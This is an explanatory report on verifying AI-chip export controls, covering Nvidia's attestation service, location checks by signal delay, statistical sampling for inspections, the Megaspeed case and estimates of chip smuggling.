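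Later in 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners receive Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so refusing could hurt a company's business. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners also had to enrol.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. They would use the service to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The announcement gave no timetable, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted. Nvidia also didn't disclose any penalty for neoclouds that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US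 national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell them more chips, but this would matter less to a company that already had all the chips it wanted.

Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is roughly 1.4 per cent of the 7 million sold by October 2025, and a smaller share of Nvidia's total sales by November 2026. Their share of the world's computing power depends on which chips they are. If all 100,000 were H100s, they would make up 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of the 24 to 34 million H100-equivalents estimated for mid-2026. If all were Blackwell Ultras, the share would be about 1 per cent at most. Probably fewer than 100,000 can attest, because the service also accepts older chips.

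The new requirement should raise these shares, but it does not cover the biggest owners, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because they are neither foreign nor neoclouds. Much of their capacity also consists of TPUs and Trainium chips, for which Nvidia holds no keys.

### Checking location by signal delay

Attestation can support a location check if the auditor also measures how long the chip takes to reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

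maximum distance = reply time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose an auditor's server in Singapore challenges a chip that an operator declares in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. The reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 300 km away. It cannot be in China, because the nearest part of mainland China, the island province of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even if part of the route used radio links, where signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the limit would rise only to 450 km.

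If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Hainan and Hong Kong. It may still be in Johor, behind a slow or indirect connection, so a long delay leaves the operator's claim unproven but does not prove that somebody has moved the chip. Operators can add delay but cannot make light travel faster, so they can make a chip look farther away than it is but not closer. This makes the test useful to an auditor who wants to confirm that chips are near a declared site.

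The reply has to depend on the chip's own key. If the server's main processor answered the timing test by itself, a server in Johor could pass while the chip was in Shanghai. If the server instead forwarded the challenge to Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds.

The time a chip takes to sign also inflates the distance limit. If an honest chip in Johor took 40 milliseconds to sign, the formula would give a limit of more than 4,000 km. The auditor could subtract the signing time, but only if nobody could make the chip sign faster than the auditor assumed. A better method is for the chip to return a short value immediately, for timing, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

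In *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2006) estimated the positions of ordinary internet computers from the delays to many known locations. Their median error was below 25 km in Western Europe and below 100 km in the United States, but nobody was trying to deceive the system. In *Dude, Where's That IP?*, Gill, Ganjali and colleagues (2010) found that operators could shift an estimate by adding delays, although the attempt became easier to detect the more precisely they tried to place the false location.

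These results suggest that delay checks with enough nearby servers can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. The checks are far too coarse to show whether it is in a declared hall or an undeclared one next door. Accelerators might also give different results from the computers used in those tests.

Fleet Intelligence might not use this method in audits. Press reports describe software that estimates a chip's position from network delays, but TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia had not specified how it would verify location. In the user documentation, a chip's site is a label called the "compute zone". According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the operator's agent supplies this label, so an operator could enter "Johor" for a server in Shanghai. A location feature of the kind the Chip Security Act might require would need a measurement that the operator could not simply type in.

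### Simultaneous challenges as a count

An auditor can also use attestation to count a whole fleet, provided all the chips answer within a short window. Suppose an operator declares 4,000 chips at each of two sites but has only 5,000 in total. On Monday the auditor challenges the first site, and 4,000 chips answer. The operator then moves 3,000 of them to the second site, which already has 1,000 running. On Friday the second site also returns 4,000 valid replies, so the auditor counts 8,000 chips in total.

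A comparison of identities would show the same 3,000 chips at both sites. The operator might reply that it had moved them for good reason and installed others in their place. If the chips at both sites had to respond within the same ten minutes, the auditor would receive replies from at most 5,000 identities, and the operator would not have time to move chips between the sites.

An operator could also cheat without moving chips between sites, by forwarding the second site's challenges over a network to chips at the first site, which would sign them correctly. However, each of those chips would then appear twice under the same identity in the same window, and the auditor would count it once. To determine which site the chips were at, the auditor would also need to check response delays, which works best when the sites are far apart.

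Two operators could also pass their audits by lending each other chips. If one is 600 chips short and its auditor counts on Tuesday, it could borrow them from a competitor and return them before the competitor's own count on Thursday. To catch this, their auditors would have to count at the same time or compare the chips' identities, which is another reason for a shared registry.

Even honest operators will not get a reply from every chip. Some will be restarting or under repair, or their network connection will have failed. If each working chip has a probability p of answering a challenge and the failures are independent, the expected number that miss all of k challenges is:

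expected missing = number of chips × (1 − p)ᵏ

If 10,000 working chips each have a probability p = 0.97 of answering a challenge, and failures are independent, an auditor should expect about 300 to miss one challenge and nine to miss two in a row. If 280 miss both, temporary faults could explain a few of them, and the auditor should ask to see the rest. But failures often affect a whole rack or hall together, so the formula will sometimes make an honest operator look suspicious. Repeating the challenge a few days later helps, but it also gives the operator time to borrow chips, so the auditor should accept late replies only from identities that the operator listed before the first challenge.

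Under Fleet Intelligence's default settings, each server presumably responds at its own time of day, so the chips are not all counted at once. With the interval set to five minutes, every Blackwell chip should respond within any five-minute window. Operators can already choose that setting, but an auditor would want to control the timing so that nobody could prepare for the count.

### Silent chips and stolen keys

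A chip in a box or a switched-off server cannot respond to an attestation request, so an attestation count is closer to the number of chips in operation than to the number an operator possesses. The chips it misses may still work, and a lender can sell them if the borrower defaults. People have to count spare parts and unopened crates like those at Megaspeed.

Tampering is the main threat to attestation by chips that do respond to requests. Someone who extracted the key from a scrapped chip could use ordinary software to sign for it, which would keep the chip in the count after its destruction. Each stolen chip key supports only one false identity, but a thief with the maker's signing key could invent any number of chips. Checking identities against a registry would limit the damage, because each invented chip would need a matching entry from the factory.

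Auditors also depend on the chipmaker in normal times. Nvidia issues the keys and the reference values, and for Fleet Intelligence it also runs the verification service and signs the reports. Using another company's verification service does not necessarily remove this dependence. Intel's service, for example, passes the evidence from Nvidia's GPUs to Nvidia's verifier.

Nvidia has a conflict of interest. It earns money from the operators it checks, and evidence that its chips had reached China could lead to penalties and stricter export rules. Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, although he had also described boxes there that Nvidia could not open. Nvidia first planned for its new chief compliance officer to report through a committee, but the officer will instead report to Huang and the board, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under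 CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. Adrian Balfour of the advisory firm Envorso told the newspaper that reporting to both was normal, and that the important question was who could hire, dismiss and pay the officer.

An outsider who receives only Nvidia's verdict cannot tell whether Nvidia has falsified the attestation results, though nothing here suggests that it does. A regulator could reduce this problem by sending its own challenges and checking the signatures itself, using Nvidia's public keys and reference values. It would still have to trust that Nvidia had issued one key per chip. It could test that by comparing the number of device certificates with production at the foundry, which earns less from a favourable result.

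Nvidia could also make its reports easier to check by publishing their signatures in a permanent public log, which it does not do. Outsiders could then see that a report existed. An auditor who received a report on 7,000 chips could ask why the operator had obtained another on 10,000 the same morning.

### Operators' objections and the replies

Nvidia has made the best-known security objection, warning that kill switches and backdoors would help hackers. It also told critics, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

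Attestation largely avoids this objection. A signed answer doesn't give anyone control of the chip, and the operator knows about the agent because it installed it. Operators can also read the source code and inspect sample output before they send anything to Nvidia. Some risk remains because installing the agent requires administrator rights, and a malicious update could do a lot of damage if it reached every server in a fleet. Operators could reduce this risk by testing each update on a few servers first.

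The privacy objection is stronger. Minute-by-minute data on power use and utilisation would show Nvidia how busy a neocloud was, and so how badly it needed more chips. Nvidia could use that knowledge when setting prices or allocating scarce products. It also has its own cloud division, so some of the neoclouds it monitors may see it as a competitor.

An auditor who only wants to count chips doesn't need most of this data, just identities, signed answers and perhaps reply times. The configuration guide lets operators leave out performance metrics and keep attestation running. Nvidia could settle much of the dispute by stating that neoclouds using these settings still meet the requirement. Identities are sensitive too, but a regulator that already receives declared capacity would learn little more from them.

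Operators that handle government or medical data may object to any outside connection. Fleet Intelligence can save monitoring data to files on a site without network access, but a file made without a fresh challenge cannot prove when the chips responded. An auditor would therefore have to bring the challenge to the site.

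## Inspecting a data centre and sampling its chips

Inspectors have to enter the building to count chips that are boxed or switched off, because nobody can challenge those chips over a network. Opening every server in a large data centre would take months, so inspectors can check a random sample instead. About 300 random checks will usually expose a shortfall of 1 per cent, even in a fleet of 100,000 chips. It is harder to stop the operator from filling the gaps before the inspectors check, and to tell a working accelerator from a convincing copy.

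### From the inventory list to the last box

The inspectors first obtain an inventory with one line for each chip. They need this to pick individual chips to check, which they couldn't do from a total such as "10,000 H100s in Johor". Each line gives the chip's identity, model, server, rack and room, and whether it is running, switched off, in a box, in the spares store or away for repair. The operator must hand over the inventory before learning which chips the inspectors will check, and must not change it afterwards.

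Next, the inspectors set a shared cut-off time for the count, for example midnight on Sunday. Suppose 800 chips leave one site on Sunday afternoon and reach another on Tuesday. Without a shared cut-off, both sites might count them, or neither might. Inspectors using the midnight cut-off treat the chips as in transit and look for them in the shipping papers and later at the second site. Until the count ends, they also record everything that enters or leaves either building.

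The inspectors then number the lines of the list and draw a sample with a random number generator that they control. They can let the operator supply part of the generator's starting number, so that the operator has no grounds to complain of a biased draw. They announce each choice only when they are in the room.

At each chosen position, inspectors compare the serial number on the label with the one read electronically from the chip. A label alone is weak evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that defendants in the Supermicro smuggling case staged thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and an accomplice using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and reapply them to the dummies' boxes. Prosecutors also say the same dummies later passed a Commerce Department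 audit, which would mean that two separate groups of inspectors accepted fake servers.

The inspectors have to confirm that each sampled chip is genuine and works. They can send it a fresh challenge from their own laptop, as in remote attestation, and give it a short computing job. A non-working replica would fail both tests. For an H100, which Nvidia's monitoring service doesn't attest, they would have to rely on the computing job and a look inside the server.

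After inspectors count the chips, they need to seal or watch them, because even a perfect count is of little use to a lender if the chips can be removed afterwards. US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025).

The inspectors check the chips outside the racks last. They open a random selection of boxes and start up the servers on a test bench, then do the same with spare parts. For chips that the operator has returned to the maker or sent away for repair, they ask the maker or repairer directly, since the operator could have written the delivery note itself. If the operator refuses to open a box, the inspectors should record its contents as unverified. An operator that declares 10,000 chips but refuses to open boxes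 holding 3,000 of them has a verified capacity of at most 7,000 chips.

### How many chips to check

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide how many containers of uranium to open. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses an approximation that works equally well for chips:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of checks, N the number of declared items, and d the number of missing items that the inspectors want to be able to detect. β is the risk they accept of finding none of those missing items, so β is 0.05 for a detection probability of 95 per cent.

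If the inspectors check n of the N items on the list, their sample leaves out any one missing chip with a probability of 1 − n/N, and leaves out all d missing chips with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. For 10,000 declared chips with 100 missing and β = 0.05, β^(1/100) is 0.9705, so the inspectors need 10,000 × 0.0295 = 295 checks.

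| Declared chips | Missing chips | Missing share | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | About 30 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | About 295 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | About 2,590 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | About 2,950 |

The number of checks needed depends far more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the fleet. If one chip in 100 is missing, an inspector choosing at random will find one missing about once in every 100 checks, whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or 100,000. When the missing share is small, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip requires roughly 3 divided by that share.

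If each check takes 15 minutes, including the walk to the rack, two inspectors could do 295 checks in about a week but would need nearly nine weeks to do 2,590. At $25,000 per H100, the smaller sample would detect a loss of $2.5 million and the larger one a loss of $250,000. A bank with $250 million of chips as collateral would probably pay for the smaller sample but not the larger one.

If 100 or more chips were missing, inspectors who checked a sample of 295 would have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them missing. If only ten were missing, the chance would be 26 per cent, so a clean sample doesn't prove that every chip is there.

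A sample that reveals missing chips also shows only roughly how many are missing. If three of the 295 chips are absent, the best estimate is that about 100 are missing from the whole fleet, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 300. To get a more precise figure, the inspectors would have to enlarge the sample or count every chip.

### How an operator can defeat a random sample

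The calculation is valid only if the operator can't predict the sample. Suppose 100 of an operator's 10,000 chips are missing, and the operator learns the night before which 295 the inspectors will check. On average, about three of those will be missing. If the inspectors read labels, the operator can pass by putting new labels on three spare servers. If they read electronic identities, the operator has to get back the actual three chips, which is much harder if it has sold them but easy if they are at another of its sites.

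An operator can also influence the sample during the visit. It may say that a chosen server is running a customer's job and offer the one next to it. Even if that is true, the inspectors shouldn't accept a substitute the operator picked. They can read the chip's identity without stopping the job, or come back to the same server that evening.

If inspectors visit sites at different times, an operator can move chips between them so that inspectors count the same chips twice, however large the sample. Attestation at different times has the same weakness. To prevent this, separate teams can visit all the sites at the same time. If there are too few inspectors, one team can seal the first site before travelling to the second.

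The formula also assumes that an inspector who checks a missing or fake chip will notice. If a check exposes a fake only half the time, the detection probability with 295 checks falls from 95 to 77 per cent. If checks never expose a fake, as prosecutors say happened with the Supermicro dummies, opening all 10,000 boxes and reading the labels would detect no more fakes than opening 295.

Inspectors save time by choosing whole servers and checking all eight chips in each, but thefts often come in clusters, which this method is less likely to detect. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers. If thieves have taken 100 chips, one from each of 100 servers, opening 37 servers gives a 95 per cent chance of detection. If they have instead emptied twelve servers and taken half the chips from a thirteenth, opening 37 gives only a 32 per cent chance. Inspectors can largely avoid this problem by reading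 the power draw of every server under load, which takes little time, and opening only a sample. An emptied server will draw much less power than the others.

All of these samples start from the operator's list, so they can reveal only chips that the operator has listed but doesn't have. To find chips missing from the list, inspectors have to pick occupied positions in the halls at random and check whether the chips there are listed. If the operator has declared 10,000 chips in a hall that contains 10,500, inspectors who check 63 random positions have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one undeclared chip. This method can't find chips in rooms that the inspectors don't know about.

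### Cameras, seals and the price of access

The most detailed published plan for such inspections is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which examines how the United States and China could check each other's AI chips under a treaty. In its "low-tech" approach, each country reports its data centres, counts the chips in them and keeps a registry. Inspectors then visit to confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. Scher and Thiergart considered this technically feasible in 2024, but expected secure location checks built into the chips to take at least two more years. When such technology isn't ready, giving inspectors greater access to the building can often replace it.

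The obstacles to that access are mostly political, because a government has to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Scher and Thiergart also assume an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on deception. An ordinary neocloud has much less to spend, but the Supermicro case suggests that even private smugglers can afford thousands of replicas. A commercial lender can get access more easily than a foreign government, since it can make access a condition of the loan.

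If inspectors cannot visit often enough to catch chips moving in and out, Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and control of the site's perimeter, for which nuclear weapons treaties provide a precedent. The American smuggling case offers some support for cameras. Prosecutors say the dummies deceived the people who came to inspect them, but a camera had recorded the preparations. Cameras on doors and loading bays would be enough for a count, though someone would still have to review the footage and compare each departing crate with the operator's records.

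Seals are cheaper, but a tamper-evident seal only shows that somebody has opened a server or crate. As Scher and Thiergart point out, it does not stop them, so the seal has to be backed by a penalty. In a working hall, routine repairs would also break seals. At an assumed replacement rate of 3 per cent a year, technicians would open servers to replace about six of every 10,000 chips a week. Seals make more sense on boxed servers, spares stores and halls not yet in use, where nobody should need to touch anything for months.

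A more drastic option is a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a version that also confirms the chip's location, and another year to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips. Two governments that distrust each other might accept this, but it would suit a bank poorly because a botched repair could destroy the chips it holds as collateral.

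Inspection would be easier with fewer, larger sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest gathering chips in a small number of data centres without changing who owns them. Testing ten sites of 10,000 chips each separately for a 1 per cent shortfall takes about 2,950 checks in total, while testing one site of 100,000 takes about 300. If inspectors cared only about the combined total, they could spread 300 checks over all ten sites, but they would still have to travel to each one, and if all the missing chips were from one site, checks at the other nine would find nothing wrong.

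Operators reasonably worry about secrecy, because a visitor can learn who the customers are, how the machines connect and how much capacity stands idle. In *A New Model for Compute Center Verification*, Curtis and Wyckoff summarise Shavit's proposal for checking how owners have used their chips, and treat protecting such secrets as a requirement for any scheme. Counting chips takes less information than checking their use. Inspectors have to know which chip they are looking at and whether it works, and they can learn both without seeing a customer's data.

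A data centre could still refuse an inspection. Curtis and Wyckoff reply that refusal would be grounds for suspicion, as it is in nuclear inspections. That is fair when the operator has agreed to the inspection in advance. Without an agreement, the operator may be refusing only because its customer's contract forbids visitors, and inspectors have to judge how suspicious the refusal is. Nvidia had to make that judgement about Megaspeed.

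### The Megaspeed inspections

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud, became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that some of its chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, nobody has proved that it diverted chips, and investigations were continuing in December 2026. By then, government agents and Nvidia employees had visited its sites several times but had not publicly established how many chips it held.

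*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times, October 2025) traced more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between June 2024 and June 2025. In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Malaysian data centre to find out why Megaspeed was buying so much. Much of the concern afterwards was about Nvidia equipment that was still in boxes. Some companies pass a check by showing inspectors the hardware and then ship it elsewhere. Three people familiar with the visit told the newspaper that officials suspected this but had no conclusive evidence.

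Unopened boxes were weak evidence at that point. Megaspeed had bought about $1 billion of equipment in roughly three months, enough for about 30,000 chips at the average price in its later import records. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. A new operator with 30,000 chips and too few finished halls would have had many unopened boxes. The right response was to record the serial numbers, seal the boxes and return later. No published account of the visit mentions these steps.

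The next official check came nine months later. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents visited the site with Singaporean authorities and interviewed a Megaspeed executive. MeriTalk takes these dates from a joint statement the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 17 November 2026. The statement also says Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025.

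Huang's testimony gives a reason for that listing. Nvidia had been checking Megaspeed's shipments itself, and its staff came to believe that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales. If both accounts are accurate, the refusal happened no later than June 2025.

Yet in October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times that employees had been there that week and had "found no evidence of diversion". He confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months but gave no reason. In December Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its visits had confirmed that "the GPUs are where they are supposed to be". These statements could be correct if Nvidia opened the boxes on a later visit. But an outsider who read them in 2025 would not have known that Megaspeed had ever kept inspectors away from part of its stock.

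### Imports compared with chips on site

Bloomberg published the most useful comparison in December 2025. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a summary on the cryptocurrency news site Cryptopolitan, gives its main figures. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited the data centres, according to inventory details that US officials had received.

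The import figures are plausible, since $4.6 billion for 136,000 GPUs is about $33,800 each, close to the $33,000 per chip in the shipment to Shanghai Kezhan. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, repeats the $4.6 billion total but dates the imports from 2022, the year before Megaspeed's launch. It cites press reports, so its figure isn't independent confirmation.

If half of the 136,000 GPUs were Blackwells, more than 60,000 of them were outside the halls that Nvidia's teams saw. If "half" refers to value and a Blackwell costs $40,000, the gap is closer to 50,000. Even if the customs figures counted dies, so that each two-die Blackwell appeared twice, the gap would still be close to 30,000. Epoch AI also interprets Bloomberg's reporting as suggesting a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips.

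Megaspeed could have been storing the chips it had imported but not installed, so the gap between imports and installed chips did not prove that any had left its possession. An Nvidia official said Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the halls. Outsiders therefore could not reconcile Megaspeed's imports with its stock.

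By then, long storage was harder to explain than in September 2024. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, and 60,000 chips are worth about $2 billion at the average import price. Few companies would choose to leave that much equipment idle, though a shortage of electricity could have forced Megaspeed to.

A site's electricity supply gives a rough limit on how many chips it can run. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres took 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia away from Megaspeed and gave it to another cloud company. If a whole site draws twice the rated power of its chips, 68.4 megawatts could run about 49,000 H100s. Running the 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported would take around 190 megawatts if they were all H100s, and more if half were Blackwells. This one contract could not have powered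 them all, but Megaspeed also used other data centres, so its total capacity may have been large enough.

### "Counted every one"

On 29 October 2026 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied where Megaspeed deployed its chips and "counted every one". Senator Elizabeth Warren put the claim to him at the Senate hearing on 3 December. According to International Business Times UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'*, he answered that his statements had been truthful and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He also told the senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

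Warren said in her opening statement that Huang had lied about the count "unless he counted with his eyes closed", because the chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The public evidence doesn't prove her claim. The Straits Times reported a Blackwell rack in Shanghai, but nobody has shown that Megaspeed ever owned it.

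Huang's testimony is a better reason for doubt. He told the committee that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating whether the company or its affiliates had smuggled chips. If Nvidia had counted every chip and still knew where each one was, it would have little left to investigate. It may have counted them all before some were moved, or it may have counted only what Megaspeed showed it. Outsiders can't tell without knowing the date of the count, the number of chips and how the closed boxes were treated.

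The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, along with six other companies that an official said had links to Megaspeed. Exports to a listed company need approval from the US government, which will probably refuse it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*. A listing is an administrative decision and doesn't establish how many chips, if any, are missing. Megaspeed says it does lawful business and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

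### A sound count of Megaspeed's chips

To count Megaspeed's chips properly, inspectors would have needed its suppliers, rather than Megaspeed itself, to provide the serial numbers of everything it had bought. This was achievable because most of the chips in the trade records that The New York Times examined came from one supplier, the California server company Aivres, so a few companies' invoices would have covered most of the stock. With a complete list, investigators could also have checked in minutes whether the Shanghai rack had once been Megaspeed's.

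They would then have needed a single cut-off date for every data centre and warehouse in Malaysia and Indonesia, because Megaspeed's stock was changing. Cryptopolitan mentions another batch of Blackwells in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put the company on a no-sell list, perhaps from stock that a server maker already held. Anyone visiting different buildings in different months could easily have counted some chips twice and missed others.

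Inspectors did not need to count every chip. With 136,000 chips declared, about 300 random checks would have had a 95 per cent chance of revealing a shortfall of 1 per cent, or 1,360 chips. If 10,000 had been missing, about 41 checks would have given the same chance. Two inspectors could have done 41 checks in about a day if the chips were all in one place, and even with travel between two countries the work would have taken days.

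Those 41 checks would have been useless if Megaspeed could choose which boxes to open. Inspectors would have had to select the boxes at random themselves, start up the servers inside and seal the remaining boxes. If the company refused to open a selected box, the inspectors would have had to report the sampled chip inside as unverified, however good the company's explanation.

Finally, the inspectors would have had to publish, or at least give regulators, the number of chips listed, sampled and absent, and the number of boxes they were refused access to. Nvidia said in mid-December 2025 that it had identified "substantially" all of the products sent to Megaspeed. If that means 98 per cent, 2,720 chips worth about $92 million were still unaccounted for. If it means 99.9 per cent, only 136 were, which a few late repair records could explain. Regulators would also have had more reason to believe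 the result if it came from an inspector that didn't sell the chips.

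## Finding installations that nobody registered

Suppose Megaspeed had kept a warehouse that appeared on none of its lists. Inspectors could have counted every chip in its other buildings without learning that the warehouse existed. A larger sample would not have helped, because it would have come from the same lists.

An operator can put extra chips in a declared building or run a whole undeclared site. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish unaccounted-for use of known data centres from hidden data centres. They point out that a cheat will choose whichever route is less likely to be detected. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of noticing 5,000 extra chips in a declared building but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site of the same size, the operator will build the hidden site. Raising the chance of detection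 in the declared building to 99 per cent would not change that choice. An operator could also split the chips between the two, so that each part is small enough to escape notice.

### Extra chips in a declared building

Extra chips in a known building are easier to find because inspectors are already inside. They can compare the halls with the floor plan, ask to see locked rooms, and check whether the chips in randomly chosen rack positions are on the operator's declared list.

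Electricity readings can reveal only large numbers of undeclared chips. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts at full load, and 500 more would add 0.7 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, so an auditor who doesn't know how busy the site is would expect anything from 8.4 to 11.2 megawatts. That range is too wide to reveal the extra 500 chips. With 5,000 extra chips, the expected range would be 12.6 to 16.8 megawatts, which is high enough to justify a search.

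### Six sources of evidence

To find an entire unregistered site, investigators need evidence that does not come from the operator. The sizes in the table are rough estimates that assume a site uses a total of 1.4 kilowatts per H100.

| Evidence | What it can detect | Smallest site it is likely to find | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chips made and registered | Chips that left the factory and have no registered holder | One chip, if serial numbers are matched, but without a location | Chips in transit, in storage or scrapped without a report |
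| Grid connections and electricity use | Large, steady demand | About 10,000 chips (14 MW) in a building of their own | Cryptocurrency mines, ordinary data centres, factories |
| Satellite and thermal images | Cooling units, generators, substations and heat | About 30,000 chips (40 MW), or fewer if investigators know where to look | Ordinary data centres, factories |
| Building and air-quality permits | Generators, turbines and planned buildings | Any site that needs a permit, where permits are public | Cancelled or reduced plans |
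| Purchases of cooling and network equipment | Orders that match no registered site | A few thousand chips | Orders for ordinary data centres |
| Informants | Whatever their work lets them see | Depends on how many people know | Mistaken or malicious tips |

An unregistered data centre can hardly avoid using electricity, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat. But many other sites use electricity too, which is one reason Baker and colleagues would rather account for AI chips. Suppose a country has 2,000 sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, four of which are undeclared AI data centres. A screening test that catches all four but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would lead inspectors to visit 104 sites, 100 of them needlessly. A lender probably couldn't afford that many visits, though a government could.

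An operator could also hide its power consumption by sharing a grid connection with another large user. An aluminium smelter may draw 400 megawatts, so 10,000 H100s on the same connection would add only 3.5 per cent to the load. Generating power on site would avoid the grid operator's notice for a while, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that data centres with their own power plants almost always connect to the grid at some point, and that gas turbines in the United States need an air-quality permit.

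The most useful detail in a purchase record is the delivery address. Racks of 72 Blackwell chips need liquid cooling and many network connections, and the firms that sell this equipment know where they sent it. An order of this equipment large enough for 20 megawatts of servers, delivered to an address with nothing in the registry, would be a good reason to visit. The order may be innocent, since ordinary data centres use much of the same equipment.

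Informants need no new technology. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but add that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99ᵐ

where m is the number of people who know. With 50 people the chance is 39 per cent, and with 500 it is over 99 per cent. A large site needs builders, electricians, technicians and guards, so it is more exposed than a small one. The calculation is too optimistic if everybody believes that the site is legal or is equally afraid to speak.

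### The gap left by smuggled chips

Records of production and sales have revealed a large gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of these chips may be running in buildings that anyone can see on a map. They are missing from the record because somebody falsified or concealed their route, so finding a building doesn't establish what is inside it.

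Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China from both ends of the smuggling route. At the supply end, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but they share some cases and both have very wide margins of error.

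The supply-end estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Known cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Before any discount for false allegations, this implies an overall total of about 350,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, and 2.8 million if 10 per cent is.

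Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of those 282,000. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 of the 136,000 imported GPUs. Epoch counts the other 50,000 as roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most were probably Blackwells. If all of them turned up in a warehouse, the total for known cases would fall to about 171,000. Epoch allows for this by setting the lower bound of Megaspeed's contribution at zero.

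Customs data can help identify the country where accelerators are unaccounted for. A data explorer listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* combines customs records with domestic production, and estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. This method is less reliable for smuggled chips because their customs papers are often false.

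### What a 2 per cent error could hide

Even without smuggling, small errors in production figures leave room for a large site. Take the 15 million H100-equivalents that The Decoder reported in January 2026, and suppose that investigators know production to within 2 per cent:

capacity that could be missing = stock × error = 15,000,000 × 0.02 = 300,000 H100-equivalents

If the registry lists 15 million chips and the factories really made 15.3 million, the totals still appear to match. Yet the missing 300,000 would be enough for a very large AI data centre. According to Epoch AI's figures, they equal the capacity of New Carlisle in June 2025, when it became the largest known site. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch's current data, has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, so the missing chips would make up about a fifth of its capacity.

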